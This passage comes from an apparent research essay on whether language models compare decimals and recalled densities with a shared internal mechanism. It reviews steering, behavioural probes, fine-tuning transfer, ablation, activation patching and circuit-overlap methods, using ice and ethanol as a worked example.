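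Before asking any density questions, the researcher can check whether different decimal pairs produce similar activation differences. If the difference for 9.8 and 9.11 points in nearly the same direction as the difference for 3.4 and 3.25, the average represents something the pairs have in common. If the differences point in many directions, the model may be ordering decimals by several rules, and a failure to transfer would more likely reflect a problem with the steering vector than how the model compares densities. The researcher should also report how many density answers moved in the wrong direction.

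Braun also found that different prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A low cosine similarity between the decimal and density vectors is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because vectors from two sets of decimal prompts with different wording might also have a low cosine similarity. Comparing the vectors from those two sets would show how much of the difference comes from wording.

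In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found similar problems with features, which are directions that a second network learns to extract from a model's activations. They reproduced some well-known steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. Features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Density, weight and hardness are similar themes, so researchers should test a vector that seems to be about density on questions about weight and hardness too. A transfer that works with only one wording of the question is probably weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

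The model may represent decimals and densities in the same arrangement but along different directions. *Beyond the Readout* tested a similar idea for text and images. Interventions for the same arithmetic operation kept 53.2% of their effect when the researchers moved them directly from one to the other. When the researchers first rotated the interventions to fit the new setting, they kept 71.8% of their effect on examples that hadn't been used to find the rotation. Testing only direct transfer would have underestimated how much text and images had in common.

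Researchers could apply the same correction to decimals and densities by matching the change from 0.81 to 0.92 in written numbers with the change from ethanol to ice. Success would show that the two magnitude codes have a similar structure, but not that the tasks share a comparator. If direct transfer failed but rotated transfer worked, researchers could next look for a component that converts one code into the other before the comparison.

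## Testing the hypothesis with behavioural probes

A behavioural probe is a set of questions designed so that different mechanisms would produce different patterns of answers and errors. It requires only the model's answers, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the leading models don't provide.

A correct answer to "Which is denser, ice or ethanol?" is little evidence of how a model compares densities, because it could get the answer right without comparing them. Errors are more useful, provided the competing explanations predict different ones. If the model rarely makes errors, the researcher can instead measure its confidence, using the same difference in log-probabilities as in the steering tests. The model should also answer without reasoning first, since it could otherwise write down the densities from memory and compare the written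 decimals.

### Distance, size and ratio effects

People compare some pairs of numbers faster than others, and psychologists have used these differences to infer how the mind represents quantity. In the distance effect, people are faster when the numbers are further apart, so 1 and 9 take less time than 1 and 2. In the size effect, people are slower when the numbers are larger but the gap is the same, so 8 and 9 take longer than 1 and 2. In the ratio effect, people get faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller increases.

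A logarithmic scale, like the one that seems to fit Qwen's number codes, would explain all three. The distance between two numbers $x$ and $y$ on it is

$$|\log x - \log y| = \log \frac{\max(x, y)}{\min(x, y)}$$

In base-10 logarithms, 1 and 9 are 0.95 apart, 1 and 2 are 0.30 apart, and 8 and 9 are 0.05 apart. The ratio effect is the most useful of the three for comparing decimals with densities, because changing the units doesn't change a ratio.

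A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no reaction time to measure. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) instead measured how similar a model's vectors for two numbers were, assuming that numbers with similar vectors are hard to tell apart. They tested the numbers 1 to 9 in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. On average, the expected curves explained 95% of the variation in similarity for the distance effect, 79% for the ratio effect and 65% for the size effect. The researchers averaged the similarities before fitting most of these curves, which makes a good fit easier to get. The study included no comparison task and no decimals.

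*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that when GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals from memory, its confidence in its answers generally rose with the difference in size. It found no such effect for the order of months or letters. When the researchers asked GPT-3 directly which of two numbers was larger, it was too certain of the right answer for any effect to show. Current models may have the same problem with easy decimals, so a probe needs many pairs of decimals that are close in value.

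Finding the same effect in two tasks doesn't show that the tasks share a magnitude code. Hu and colleagues found almost perfect distance and ratio effects in most of their number tasks, although Qwen2.5-Math represented those tasks in largely separate subspaces.

Even the evidence for a logarithmic scale depends partly on the method. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) placed numbers near successive powers of ten on a single line and measured the factor by which the steps between them grew. This factor would be 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic one. Across six models, it was between 0.54 and 1.33 when the line followed the direction of greatest variation, but between 1.15 and 14.87 when they chose the line to predict the numbers' values. In Pythia-2.8B, random letter strings of similar length to the numbers gave nearly the same factor as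 the numbers did on the first kind of line, so some of the apparent compression may reflect length.

### Weber's law in language models

The most thorough attempt to compare a model's number scale with its answers is a preregistered study from March 2026. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether models follow a law that describes much of human perception. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference $\Delta S$ that someone can notice is a fixed fraction $k$ of the magnitude $S$:

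$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k, \qquad \log(S + \Delta S) - \log S = \log(1 + k)$$

The law suggests a logarithmic scale because, as the second equation shows, the smallest noticeable difference always covers the same distance on it. The constant $k$ is called the Weber fraction. For numbers, Cacioli cites a human range of 0.10 to 0.25.

Cacioli first examined the models' vectors for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, 19 durations and 14 distances. For each pair of values, he measured how far apart the vectors were, then checked whether these distances followed the differences between the values or between their logarithms. The logarithms fitted better in every layer of the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for all three kinds of quantity. In Llama's best layers for numbers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. The logarithms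 also fitted better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later and tested only on numbers, but the correlations were somewhat weaker.

The second test was to identify which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represented the larger quantity. The larger quantity was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller.

| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction (95% interval) | Better predictor of accuracy |
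|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.36) | ratio |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | 0.53 | absolute difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.18 (0.04 to 1.53) | ratio |

The vectors therefore match the models' answers only in part. All three models had a roughly logarithmic scale for numbers, but only two gave answers that depended on the ratio between the numbers in the way Weber's law predicts. The mismatch was greater for durations and distances. Llama and Mistral had logarithmic scales for these too, but their accuracy was between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing.

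That last result is weaker evidence against a general comparator than it seems, because the questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days". The models' vectors for equal amounts in different units were less alike than their vectors for different amounts in the same unit. The preregistered plan called for a repeat with a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli didn't run it. The models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes, which is a good reason to begin a density probe with figures in g/cm³ only.

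The behavioural figures for numbers also need caution. Llama was right 75.2% of the time when the quantities differed by only 5%. If the threshold for noticing a difference is the conventional 75% correct, this would imply a Weber fraction near 0.05, rather than 0.20, before the paper's correction for position bias. Llama also got about 11% of questions wrong when one quantity was three times the other, so closeness can't be the only source of error. The paper reports in one place that Mistral scored 50.0% on plain pairs of digits, and in another that it scored near the maximum on symbolic comparisons. This undermines the paper's claim that Mistral can't use its number scale to produce an answer.

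Cacioli also shifted the vectors along a direction that tracks size. In Llama's layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was little larger than that of random shifts. Finding a scale in the model's vectors that places ice above ethanol would therefore not show that the model uses that scale to decide which is denser.

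### A question set around ice and ethanol

Ice and ethanol make a good pair for a behavioural probe, but the ethanol figure should be 0.789 g/cm³, the density of pure ethanol at 20 °C. The 0.81 used earlier came from one measured sample. Ice has a density of 0.917 g/cm³ at 0 °C, which rounds to 0.92. Ethanol becomes slightly denser as it cools, but not enough to make it denser than ice.

Reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would put 0.789 above 0.92, because 789 is more than 92. The length heuristic, which picks the number with more digits, gives the same wrong answer. If the densities are 0.81 and 0.92 instead, neither rule gives a wrong answer, because both numbers have two digits after the point.

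The same comparison can take four forms:

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Bare decimals | Which is larger, 0.92 or 0.789? |
| Stated densities | Sample K has a density of 0.92 g/cm³ and sample T has a density of 0.789 g/cm³. Which is denser? |
| Masses and volumes | Sample K has a mass of 460 g and a volume of 500 cm³. Sample T has a mass of 789 g and a volume of 1,000 cm³. Which is denser? |
| Names only | Which is denser, ice or ethanol? |

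The labels K and T prevent the model from answering from memory. In the third form, the heavier sample is the less dense one, so a model that went by mass would make the same mistake as one that misread the decimals. A second version avoids this by making K the heavier sample, with a mass of 1,840 g and a volume of 2,000 cm³, which keeps its density at 0.92.

One pair of substances isn't enough. The full set should contain a few hundred, including both close and distant pairs, and pairs that the whole-number reading puts in the right order as well as the wrong one. Here are some examples:

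| Denser substance | Less dense substance | Ratio | Order under the whole-number reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| boron, 2.34 | graphite, 2.267 | 1.03 | wrong |
| ice, 0.92 | ethanol, 0.789 | 1.17 | wrong |
| ice, 0.92 | lithium, 0.534 | 1.72 | wrong |
| liquid water, 0.997 | ice, 0.92 | 1.08 | right |
| ethanol, 0.789 | lithium, 0.534 | 1.48 | right |

The researcher has to check the densities in more than one reference work. Published figures range from 2.34 to 2.46 for boron and from 2.2 to 2.267 for graphite, so boron is denser whichever figures are right. The researcher should leave out pairs whose ranges overlap, such as silicone rubber and PMMA, and should also ask the model for each density separately. If it gives 0.95 for ethanol, when the correct figure is about 0.79, a wrong answer to the names-only question is a failure of memory, and its comparator may be working properly.

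### What each explanation predicts

A shared comparator would order the sizes in all four forms. A shared reading error would arise earlier, when the model turns a written decimal into a size, so it could affect two tasks even if each had its own comparator. If the tasks use separate mechanisms, each form could have its own pattern of errors.

| Test | Shared comparator | Shared reading error | Separate mechanisms |
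|---|---|---|---|
| Bare decimals | errors mostly on close pairs | errors where the whole-number reading is wrong | either pattern, or another |
| Stated densities | same close pairs go wrong | same misread pairs go wrong | errors need not match those on decimals |
| Masses and volumes | same close pairs go wrong, plus errors in calculation | pairs with misleading decimals are no worse than others | errors may follow mass or volume |
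| Names only | same close pairs go wrong, plus errors in recall | pairs with misleading decimals are no worse than others | errors may follow fame or association |
| Writing 0.92 as 0.920 | little change | most errors in the first two forms disappear | may help one form and not the other |

The last row is the simplest test, because adding a zero changes a number's length but not its value. If the model gets "0.92 or 0.789" wrong and "0.920 or 0.789" right, the error can't be due to how close the two values are.

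The most surprising result would be a model that did worse on names-only questions, such as "Ice or ethanol?", when the usual written densities were misleading. These questions contain no digits to misread, so an effect would suggest that recalled densities keep some trace of how people write them, and that the model orders them in much the same way as written decimals. Researchers would have to rule out other differences between the two groups of substances, such as how well known they are.

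Overall accuracy can't distinguish these patterns, but a curve for each form can help. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two values in the order in which they appear, a simple model of the answers is

$$P(\text{model chooses the first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + k\,\log(x_1/x_2)\right)}}$$

Here $b$ is a preference for the first option and $k$ is now the model's sensitivity to the ratio. A shared comparator should give similar values of $k$ for bare decimals and stated densities. $k$ could be lower for names, because a noisy memory makes any comparison less reliable. Similar values of $b$ wouldn't support the hypothesis, since a preference for the first option could appear in any two-choice question.

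### Do the errors coincide?

If one mechanism produces both kinds of answer, the model might get the same items wrong in both tasks. Suppose it answers 200 matched items (figures invented), with 60 errors on the decimals and 40 on the densities. If the errors were independent, the expected number of items wrong in both tasks would be

$$\frac{60 \times 40}{200} = 12$$

If the actual overlap is 20, that looks like strong evidence of a connection, because chance alone would make the overlap vary with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

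However, some items are harder than others in both tasks. Suppose 100 of the items are close pairs, and that these account for 50 of the decimal errors and 35 of the density errors. The expected overlap has to be calculated separately for hard and easy items, then added up:

| Items | Number | Decimal errors | Density errors | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 35 | 17.5 |
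| Easy | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 18 |

The expected overlap is now 18, and the observed 20 is less than one standard deviation above it. Two separate mechanisms that were both less accurate on close pairs could easily produce this result. An overlap of 30 would be much harder to explain that way.

Closeness is only one source of difficulty, so the researcher should also consider the number of digits, the order of the options, how well known the substances are, and whether the whole-number reading is misleading. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses this kind of control to re-examine results on school maths problems. It measures a question's digit load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, then tests whether differences between versions of the problems remain significant after controlling for this load. For comparisons, the ratio between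 the two values would be a better measure, because 0.92 and 0.91 are harder to order than 0.92 and 0.21, although both pairs have the same number of digits.

Controlling for difficulty can also hide a shared mechanism. If one comparator serves both tasks and fails mainly on close pairs, correcting for closeness removes much of the evidence that the tasks share it. An overlap of 18 therefore doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate. The overlap that remains after the correction is informative mainly when a comparator makes errors unrelated to general difficulty. For example, the comparison neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might be less reliable in some of the ranges they cover than in others, for both decimals and densities.

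Two comparisons would help interpret the overlap in errors between tasks. Repeating the decimal questions in different words would show how consistent the errors are within one task, which limits how much overlap to expect between tasks. Asking about matched pairs of cities or dates, with the same answer format, would show how much of the overlap comes from general answering habits.

### Training on decimals and testing on densities

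A researcher can also fine-tune a model on decimal comparisons, without any questions about substances, and measure whether its density judgements improve. If both tasks use the same comparator, improving it for decimals should also help with densities.

*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful template for this experiment. The researchers trained small transformers simultaneously on addition with numbers of up to 16 digits and on a related task, such as subtraction, with numbers of up to 32 digits. The models could then often add numbers longer than any they had seen in addition problems. Training on addition alone didn't have this effect. Nor did pairing addition with a control task that used the same format but only required copying the first number, so seeing longer numbers wasn't enough.

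Cai and colleagues also ablated attention heads one at a time. Transfer tended to be better when the ablations had more similar effects on the two tasks, which suggests that the tasks used some of the same heads. But the results differed considerably between training runs that used the same data but different random starting points, so one fine-tuned model would be weak evidence about whether decimals and densities share a mechanism.

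The size of the transfer needs a comparison with direct training. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) uses a measure called transfer gain, which in this case would be

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{decimal}} - A_0}{A_{\text{density}} - A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is accuracy on density questions before training, $A_{\text{decimal}}$ is accuracy after training on decimals, and $A_{\text{density}}$ is accuracy after training on other density questions. If these are 60%, 72% and 90%, the gain is 0.4, so decimal training gives 40% of the improvement that density training does.

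A low gain wouldn't rule out a shared mechanism, because fine-tuning can teach a model habits that suit the training questions and harm it elsewhere. For example, entity matching means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, which is the same kind of decision for products and academic publications. Yet training Llama 8B models on products made them 11 points worse on publications, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed and false matches.

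A high gain is also ambiguous, because the model might have become better at reading or answering. Decimal training could teach it to line up digits correctly after the point, which would help with stated densities even if the model used separate mechanisms to compare decimals and densities. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports a similar effect between less closely related tasks. Training on text classification improved a model's results on maths word problems, which the study attributes partly to better handling of grammatical structure.

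Better answering is at least as likely an explanation. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mixed-notation comparisons, its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 94.4%, but even before fine-tuning, a probe could identify the larger number 98.4% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to report the answer.

Seeing which forms of density question improve can help to separate these explanations. If the model has become better at reading decimals, it should improve on questions that state the densities, especially when reading the decimal part as a whole number gives the wrong answer, but not on questions that only name the substances. If it has become better at answering two-choice questions, it should improve on any similar question, including "Which is in Peru, Lima or Quito?" If its comparator has improved, it should improve most on close pairs, in all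 the forms that use the comparator. A stricter test could train the model only on decimals with the same number of digits, so that it doesn't learn to deal with different lengths. A second model should train on questions in the same format that don't involve magnitude.

Training in a specific error might be more informative than training for general improvement. For example, a researcher could train the model to rank decimals between 0.78 and 0.80 above those between 0.90 and 0.93, while ordering all others correctly. If the model then began to rank ethanol (about 0.79 g/cm³) as denser than ice (about 0.92 g/cm³), but still ranked most other substances correctly, an improved ability to read or answer questions could not explain the change. However, the model might learn the error as a list of exceptions for written numbers, in which case a lack of transfer would reveal little.

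Even successful transfer is evidence only about the model after training. The similarity between tasks that Cai and colleagues measured changed during training, so fine-tuning might create a shared mechanism that the original model lacked. The researcher would have to examine the model's internals before and after training to find out.

### Different mechanisms, same answers

The main limit of behavioural probes is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Almost any system that compares two noisy estimates will make more mistakes when the values are close. Separate comparators for decimals and densities could therefore have matching error curves and fail on many of the same items.

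Quite different systems can show similar patterns of behaviour. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a simple neural network that reproduces the human distance and ratio effects for single digits and also generalises to decimals. This does not show that the network and a human brain share a circuit. The models that Sasaki and colleagues tested also did worst on close quantities, although they seemed to rely on crude cues. The same problem affects Walsh's theory of a common magnitude system in people, insofar as it relies on behavioural similarities.

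A single comparator could also produce different errors in the two tasks if it received accurate sizes for written decimals and poor ones for remembered densities, so different errors would not prove that the mechanisms are separate. Stating the densities in the prompt gives the fairest behavioural test, because the model then receives the same figures in both tasks. With stated densities, however, it is also easiest to mistake a shared reading error for a shared comparator, so the researcher would still need to compare the results with those for masses and volumes.

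## What would count as evidence against a shared circuit

To refute the hypothesis, a researcher has to change something inside the model, because patterns of errors can't settle the question. The change has to produce a result that would be unlikely if the same neurons ordered both kinds of quantity. The table ranks the main possible results, from the strongest evidence against the hypothesis to the weakest.

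| Finding | Weight against a shared comparator | How a shared comparator could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating some comparison neurons impairs decimals and spares densities, and ablating others does the reverse | very strong | backup components, or neurons that cover different ranges of numbers |
| A decision signal controls the answers within each task but has no effect when patched into the other task | strong | the density task uses further information that overrides the patch |
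| The decimal circuit can do other comparisons but not stated densities | moderate | the circuit omits the link between a figure and a name |
| An ablation impairs densities and spares decimals, and nothing does the reverse | weak | density questions need extra steps |
| The two circuits have few connections in common | weak | the method of finding circuits |
| Accuracies or directions differ, or a decimal repair doesn't help densities | very weak | differences that arise before the comparison |

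### Double dissociation

Suppose that switching off some neurons lowers a model's accuracy on stated densities from 90% to 60% but leaves its accuracy on decimals at 95%. Those neurons may compare only densities, or they may be part of a shared comparator. Density questions may be harder, since the model also has to connect each figure with a name, so slight damage to a shared comparator might affect them first. A second ablation that impairs decimals but spares densities, completing a double dissociation, would rule out this second explanation, because if density questions were simply more fragile, that ablation would have impaired them too.

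The choice of what to ablate matters a great deal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They then measured how much each task suffered when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated the others. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

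$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than ablating a different task's. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Switching off whole MLP blocks would therefore probably impair comparisons of decimals and densities alike, whether or not they shared a comparator, so the test has to use neurons.

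Li and Subramani defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its examples. This common set made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit for heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. Two halves of the decimal questions might therefore depend on largely different neurons, and a researcher could find a double dissociation between them even though the task is the same. The risk is greater in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose comparison neurons in layer 14 respond only within limited ranges. Ablating the neurons that respond to numbers near 9 might impair "9.8 or 9.11" without affecting comparisons of densities near 0.9. It would help to use the same figures in both tasks and to try first to dissociate two sets of decimals. A separation between decimals and densities means little unless it is clearly larger than the separation between those two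 sets.

The ablations must also act on the comparison itself. Switching off neurons that process the digits after a decimal point would impair decimal comparisons but spare comparisons of recalled densities, and switching off neurons that store facts about substances would do the reverse. The two tasks could still share a comparison mechanism despite this double dissociation, because their inputs differ. A more convincing experiment would give the densities in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall them, and show that a linear probe can still recover both values after the ablation even though the model no longer orders them correctly.

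*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a search can find attention heads whose removal causes a particular impairment. Just as neurologists map the brain from the effects of injuries, its researchers looked for sets of heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They removed heads until a classifier gave the model's answer a probability above 0.5 of showing the intended type of aphasia, then restored as many as they could without losing the effect. This worked in 38 of 42 settings across seven models. Other search methods often produced what the study calls model scrambles, such as loops and stray brackets, which no patient produces.

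A search for neurons whose removal impairs comparisons of densities but not decimals would probably also succeed, if only by exploiting quirks of the questions. The researcher therefore has to choose the neurons on one set of questions and measure the damage on another. The researcher also has to check that the model's wrong answers still name one of the two options. If the model replies to "ice or ethanol?" with brackets, the damage isn't specific to comparing densities.

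One-way dissociations are easier to find and much less informative. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule and others combined several. In one of the models, they ablated the parts of the combined-proof circuits that weren't in the single-rule circuits. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This would be expected if combined proofs use the single-rule mechanisms plus something extra. Density judgement could similarly use the same comparator as decimal comparison, with additional steps around it.

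### Patching the decision from one task to the other

The next most damaging finding would come from activation patching. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a direction after layer 15 carries the outcome of a comparison between whole numbers. Researchers might find a similar signal for decimals and another for stated densities. They could then copy the signal from a run in which the first item is larger into a run in which the second is larger. If this reversed 90% of answers when both runs compared decimals and 85% when both compared densities, but only 2% when the signal was copied from a decimal run into a density run, that would be strong evidence against a shared circuit.

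An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction in the residual stream, and its activation changes only the amount and sign. If the same neurons compared decimals and densities, their results would lie along the same directions in both tasks, so a patch from one task should work in the other. It should work even if the model compared decimals at one token and densities at another, because the same neurons operate at every token. As with steering, a difference in layers would matter, since each neuron belongs to one layer.

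This evidence is weaker than a double dissociation because a patch can fail for reasons downstream of the comparator. In a density question, a later head has to turn "the second one" into the name of a substance, and it might use other information from the run that contradicts the patch. The within-task patch shows that the signal can control the answer, but because the signal comes from another density run, the patch may also carry over some of that other information. Patching only the decision direction at that token reduces this difference between the two patches. The controls for steering, including questions such as "Lima or Quito?", apply here too.

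### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Most published comparisons of circuits measure how similar two whole circuits are, from the prompt to the answer, without trying to find a comparator. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) distinguishes two quite different ways to measure this similarity.

A circuit in this sense is a set of edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. To find the important ones, researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted prompt, a near copy with a different right answer. They then estimate how much the model's answer would change if a given edge carried its activation from the corrupted prompt. Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

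$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task can do another. The model receives a prompt from task $A$, but every edge outside the circuit for task $B$ carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the whole model's score on the normal prompt, $m_{\varnothing}$ its score on the corrupted prompt, and $m_B$ its score with only the circuit for $B$ intact, then

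$$F(B \to A) = \frac{m_B - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit for $B$ does task $A$ as well as the whole model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

Two circuits can differ in how faithful each is on the other's task, even though their overlap is a single number. Suppose the decimal circuit has 100 edges, the density circuit has 300, and they share 60. The overlap is 60/340, or about 0.18. The density prompt says that sample K has a density of 0.92 g/cm³ and sample T has 0.789, and the corrupted prompt swaps the figures. The model's score for K minus its score for T is 4 on the normal prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. With only the decimal circuit intact, it is 2. The decimal circuit's faithfulness on densities is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The density circuit's faithfulness on decimals might be only 0.1, because it lacks 40 of the decimal circuit's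 edges and one of them is indispensable for decimals.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 Small. The circuits for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and for naming a capital's country had a fairly high overlap of 0.58, measured on components rather than edges. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task, one with prices and one with sequences of years, had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap and faithfulness are strongly correlated across all pairs of tasks (0.86), but that a moderate overlap predicts little about faithfulness. Sometimes one connection matters more than hundreds of others. The edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial, and a circuit without it can be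 useless.

Later work has made overlap look less dependable still. An overlap of 0.11 sounds low, but its meaning depends on the size of the circuits. If each of two random circuits contains a share $p$ of the model's parts, their expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.01 for circuits with 2.5% of the model's parts and 0.14 for circuits with 25%, so an overlap of 0.11 would be far above chance in the first case and slightly below it in the second.

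Circuits for the same task can also have little in common. Li and Subramani extracted circuits with two methods. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Sheng and Fu compared two versions of a model trained on the same proofs, one with ordinary weights and one with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. The ten most important attention heads in each version had an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had chosen among them by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They recommend always reporting the extraction method, the rule for ties and a random baseline.

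The closest existing test to a comparison of decimals and densities is in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025). It compared a circuit for simple arithmetic with one for the year-span task in Llama-3 8B and found no especially high overlap, even though both tasks involve numbers. This is weak evidence about two tasks that both require a comparison, because the arithmetic task requires addition instead. The paper also found that the circuits for all ten of its main tasks, most of them non-numerical, included every MLP block in the model. The MLP blocks in layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the model compares whole numbers, would therefore probably appear in the circuit for almost any task.

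Cross-task faithfulness is the better measure, but it can be low even if the two tasks fully share a comparator. The decimal circuit would not include the edges that retrieve the density of ice from the word "ice". If a question names the substances without giving their densities, those edges would carry activations from the corrupted prompt, and faithfulness would be close to zero. The test should therefore use questions that state the densities, or combine the density circuit's edges up to the comparison with the decimal circuit's edges from there on. Low faithfulness would then be moderately good evidence against a shared comparator.

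### Language and arithmetic as a worked case

In an October 2026 study, Kisako and colleagues ran such a test to see whether models process language and arithmetic in separate circuits, as the human brain largely seems to. They used ten tasks and five models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Two tasks were sums, one in digits and one in number words. Three were purely linguistic: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a word's category. The other five included school word problems and spelling out an expression.

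For each task, they wrote 500 pairs of normal and corrupted prompts and kept the 2.5% of edges with the highest scores. Overlap between the circuits was mostly low, but it was higher between sums in digits and sums in words, and between spelling out an expression and the reverse. The table gives the faithfulness of some of the Qwen3-8B circuits.

| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Verb | Pronoun | Category |
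|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Verb | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The circuits for the two kinds of sum are almost interchangeable but nearly useless for the three language tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits, and see no clear evidence of a shared one.

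The separation is weaker in the reverse direction. The language circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on sums, which is 38% to 48% of what the arithmetic circuits score on their own tasks. The category circuit scores higher on sums in digits (0.29) than on choosing a verb (0.07), although the category and verb tasks are both linguistic. On these figures, the separation is closer to a one-way dissociation than a double one. Part of the language circuits' score on sums may come from connections that help with almost any answer, and Kisako and colleagues warn that a few such connections could support several tasks. The separation became clearer when they sized each circuit to score at least 0.85 on its own task.

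Two of the other tasks are a closer parallel to decimals and densities, because they apply much the same operation to different material. In one, the model names the first term to calculate in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5. In the other, it names the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The sentence circuit scored only 0.18 on expressions, and the expression circuit only 0.14 on sentences. The verb circuit, which comes from an unrelated task, scored higher on expressions, at 0.31. The two tasks therefore don't share a circuit, even though the same abstract description fits both.

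Those scores were also based only on the first token of the answer. When the researchers scored the whole answer, most of the language circuits did worse on expressions, which is another reason to score whole answers when testing decimals.

### Findings that count for little

A large difference in accuracy between two tasks is compatible with a shared mechanism. Qwen3-4B got 92% of the sums written in digits right but 60% of the sums written in words. Yet the circuit for digits scored 0.58 on words, close to the 0.60 scored by the circuit for words, and the two circuits did equally well on digits. A model that was 95% accurate on decimals and 65% accurate on densities could likewise be using one comparator for both.

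Different directions for the same quantity are no better as evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents the first and second numbers along almost perpendicular directions within a single comparison, so two tasks could easily use different directions and still feed the same neurons. The difference would be more relevant if it remained where the comparison neurons read the residual stream.

If a repair improves decimal comparison but not density comparison, that is evidence against a shared comparator only if the repair has been shown to act on the comparator. One way to show this would be to find that a probe could already read the sizes correctly before the repair, and that the repair changed how the model ordered them. Transluce improved decimal comparison by removing neurons associated with Bible verses, which a question about the densities of ice and ethanol is unlikely to activate. A repair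 of this kind should leave recalled densities unchanged whether or not the comparator is shared.

### Interpreting a null result

Much of the evidence against a shared circuit consists of null results, such as an ablation that leaves density answers unchanged or a patch that fails to carry over between tasks. The tasks could be separate, but the intervention could also have been too narrow, the test too small, or a real effect too hard to detect.

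Positive controls, which are tasks on which the intervention ought to work, deal with the first possibility. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov added the price and sequence versions of the greater-than task because they couldn't have interpreted a failure to transfer without some pairs that did transfer. The sums in digits and words play the same role in Kisako's study. For decimals, good controls would be the same question in different words and a comparison of lengths, such as 0.92 m and 0.789 m. If ablating the "decimal comparator" impaired neither, the neurons would be specific to one prompt, and intact density comparisons wouldn't be evidence against a shared circuit. This is a real danger, since *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that steering generalised well across tasks while the effects of ablation were much more tied to the setting in which the researchers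 had found them.

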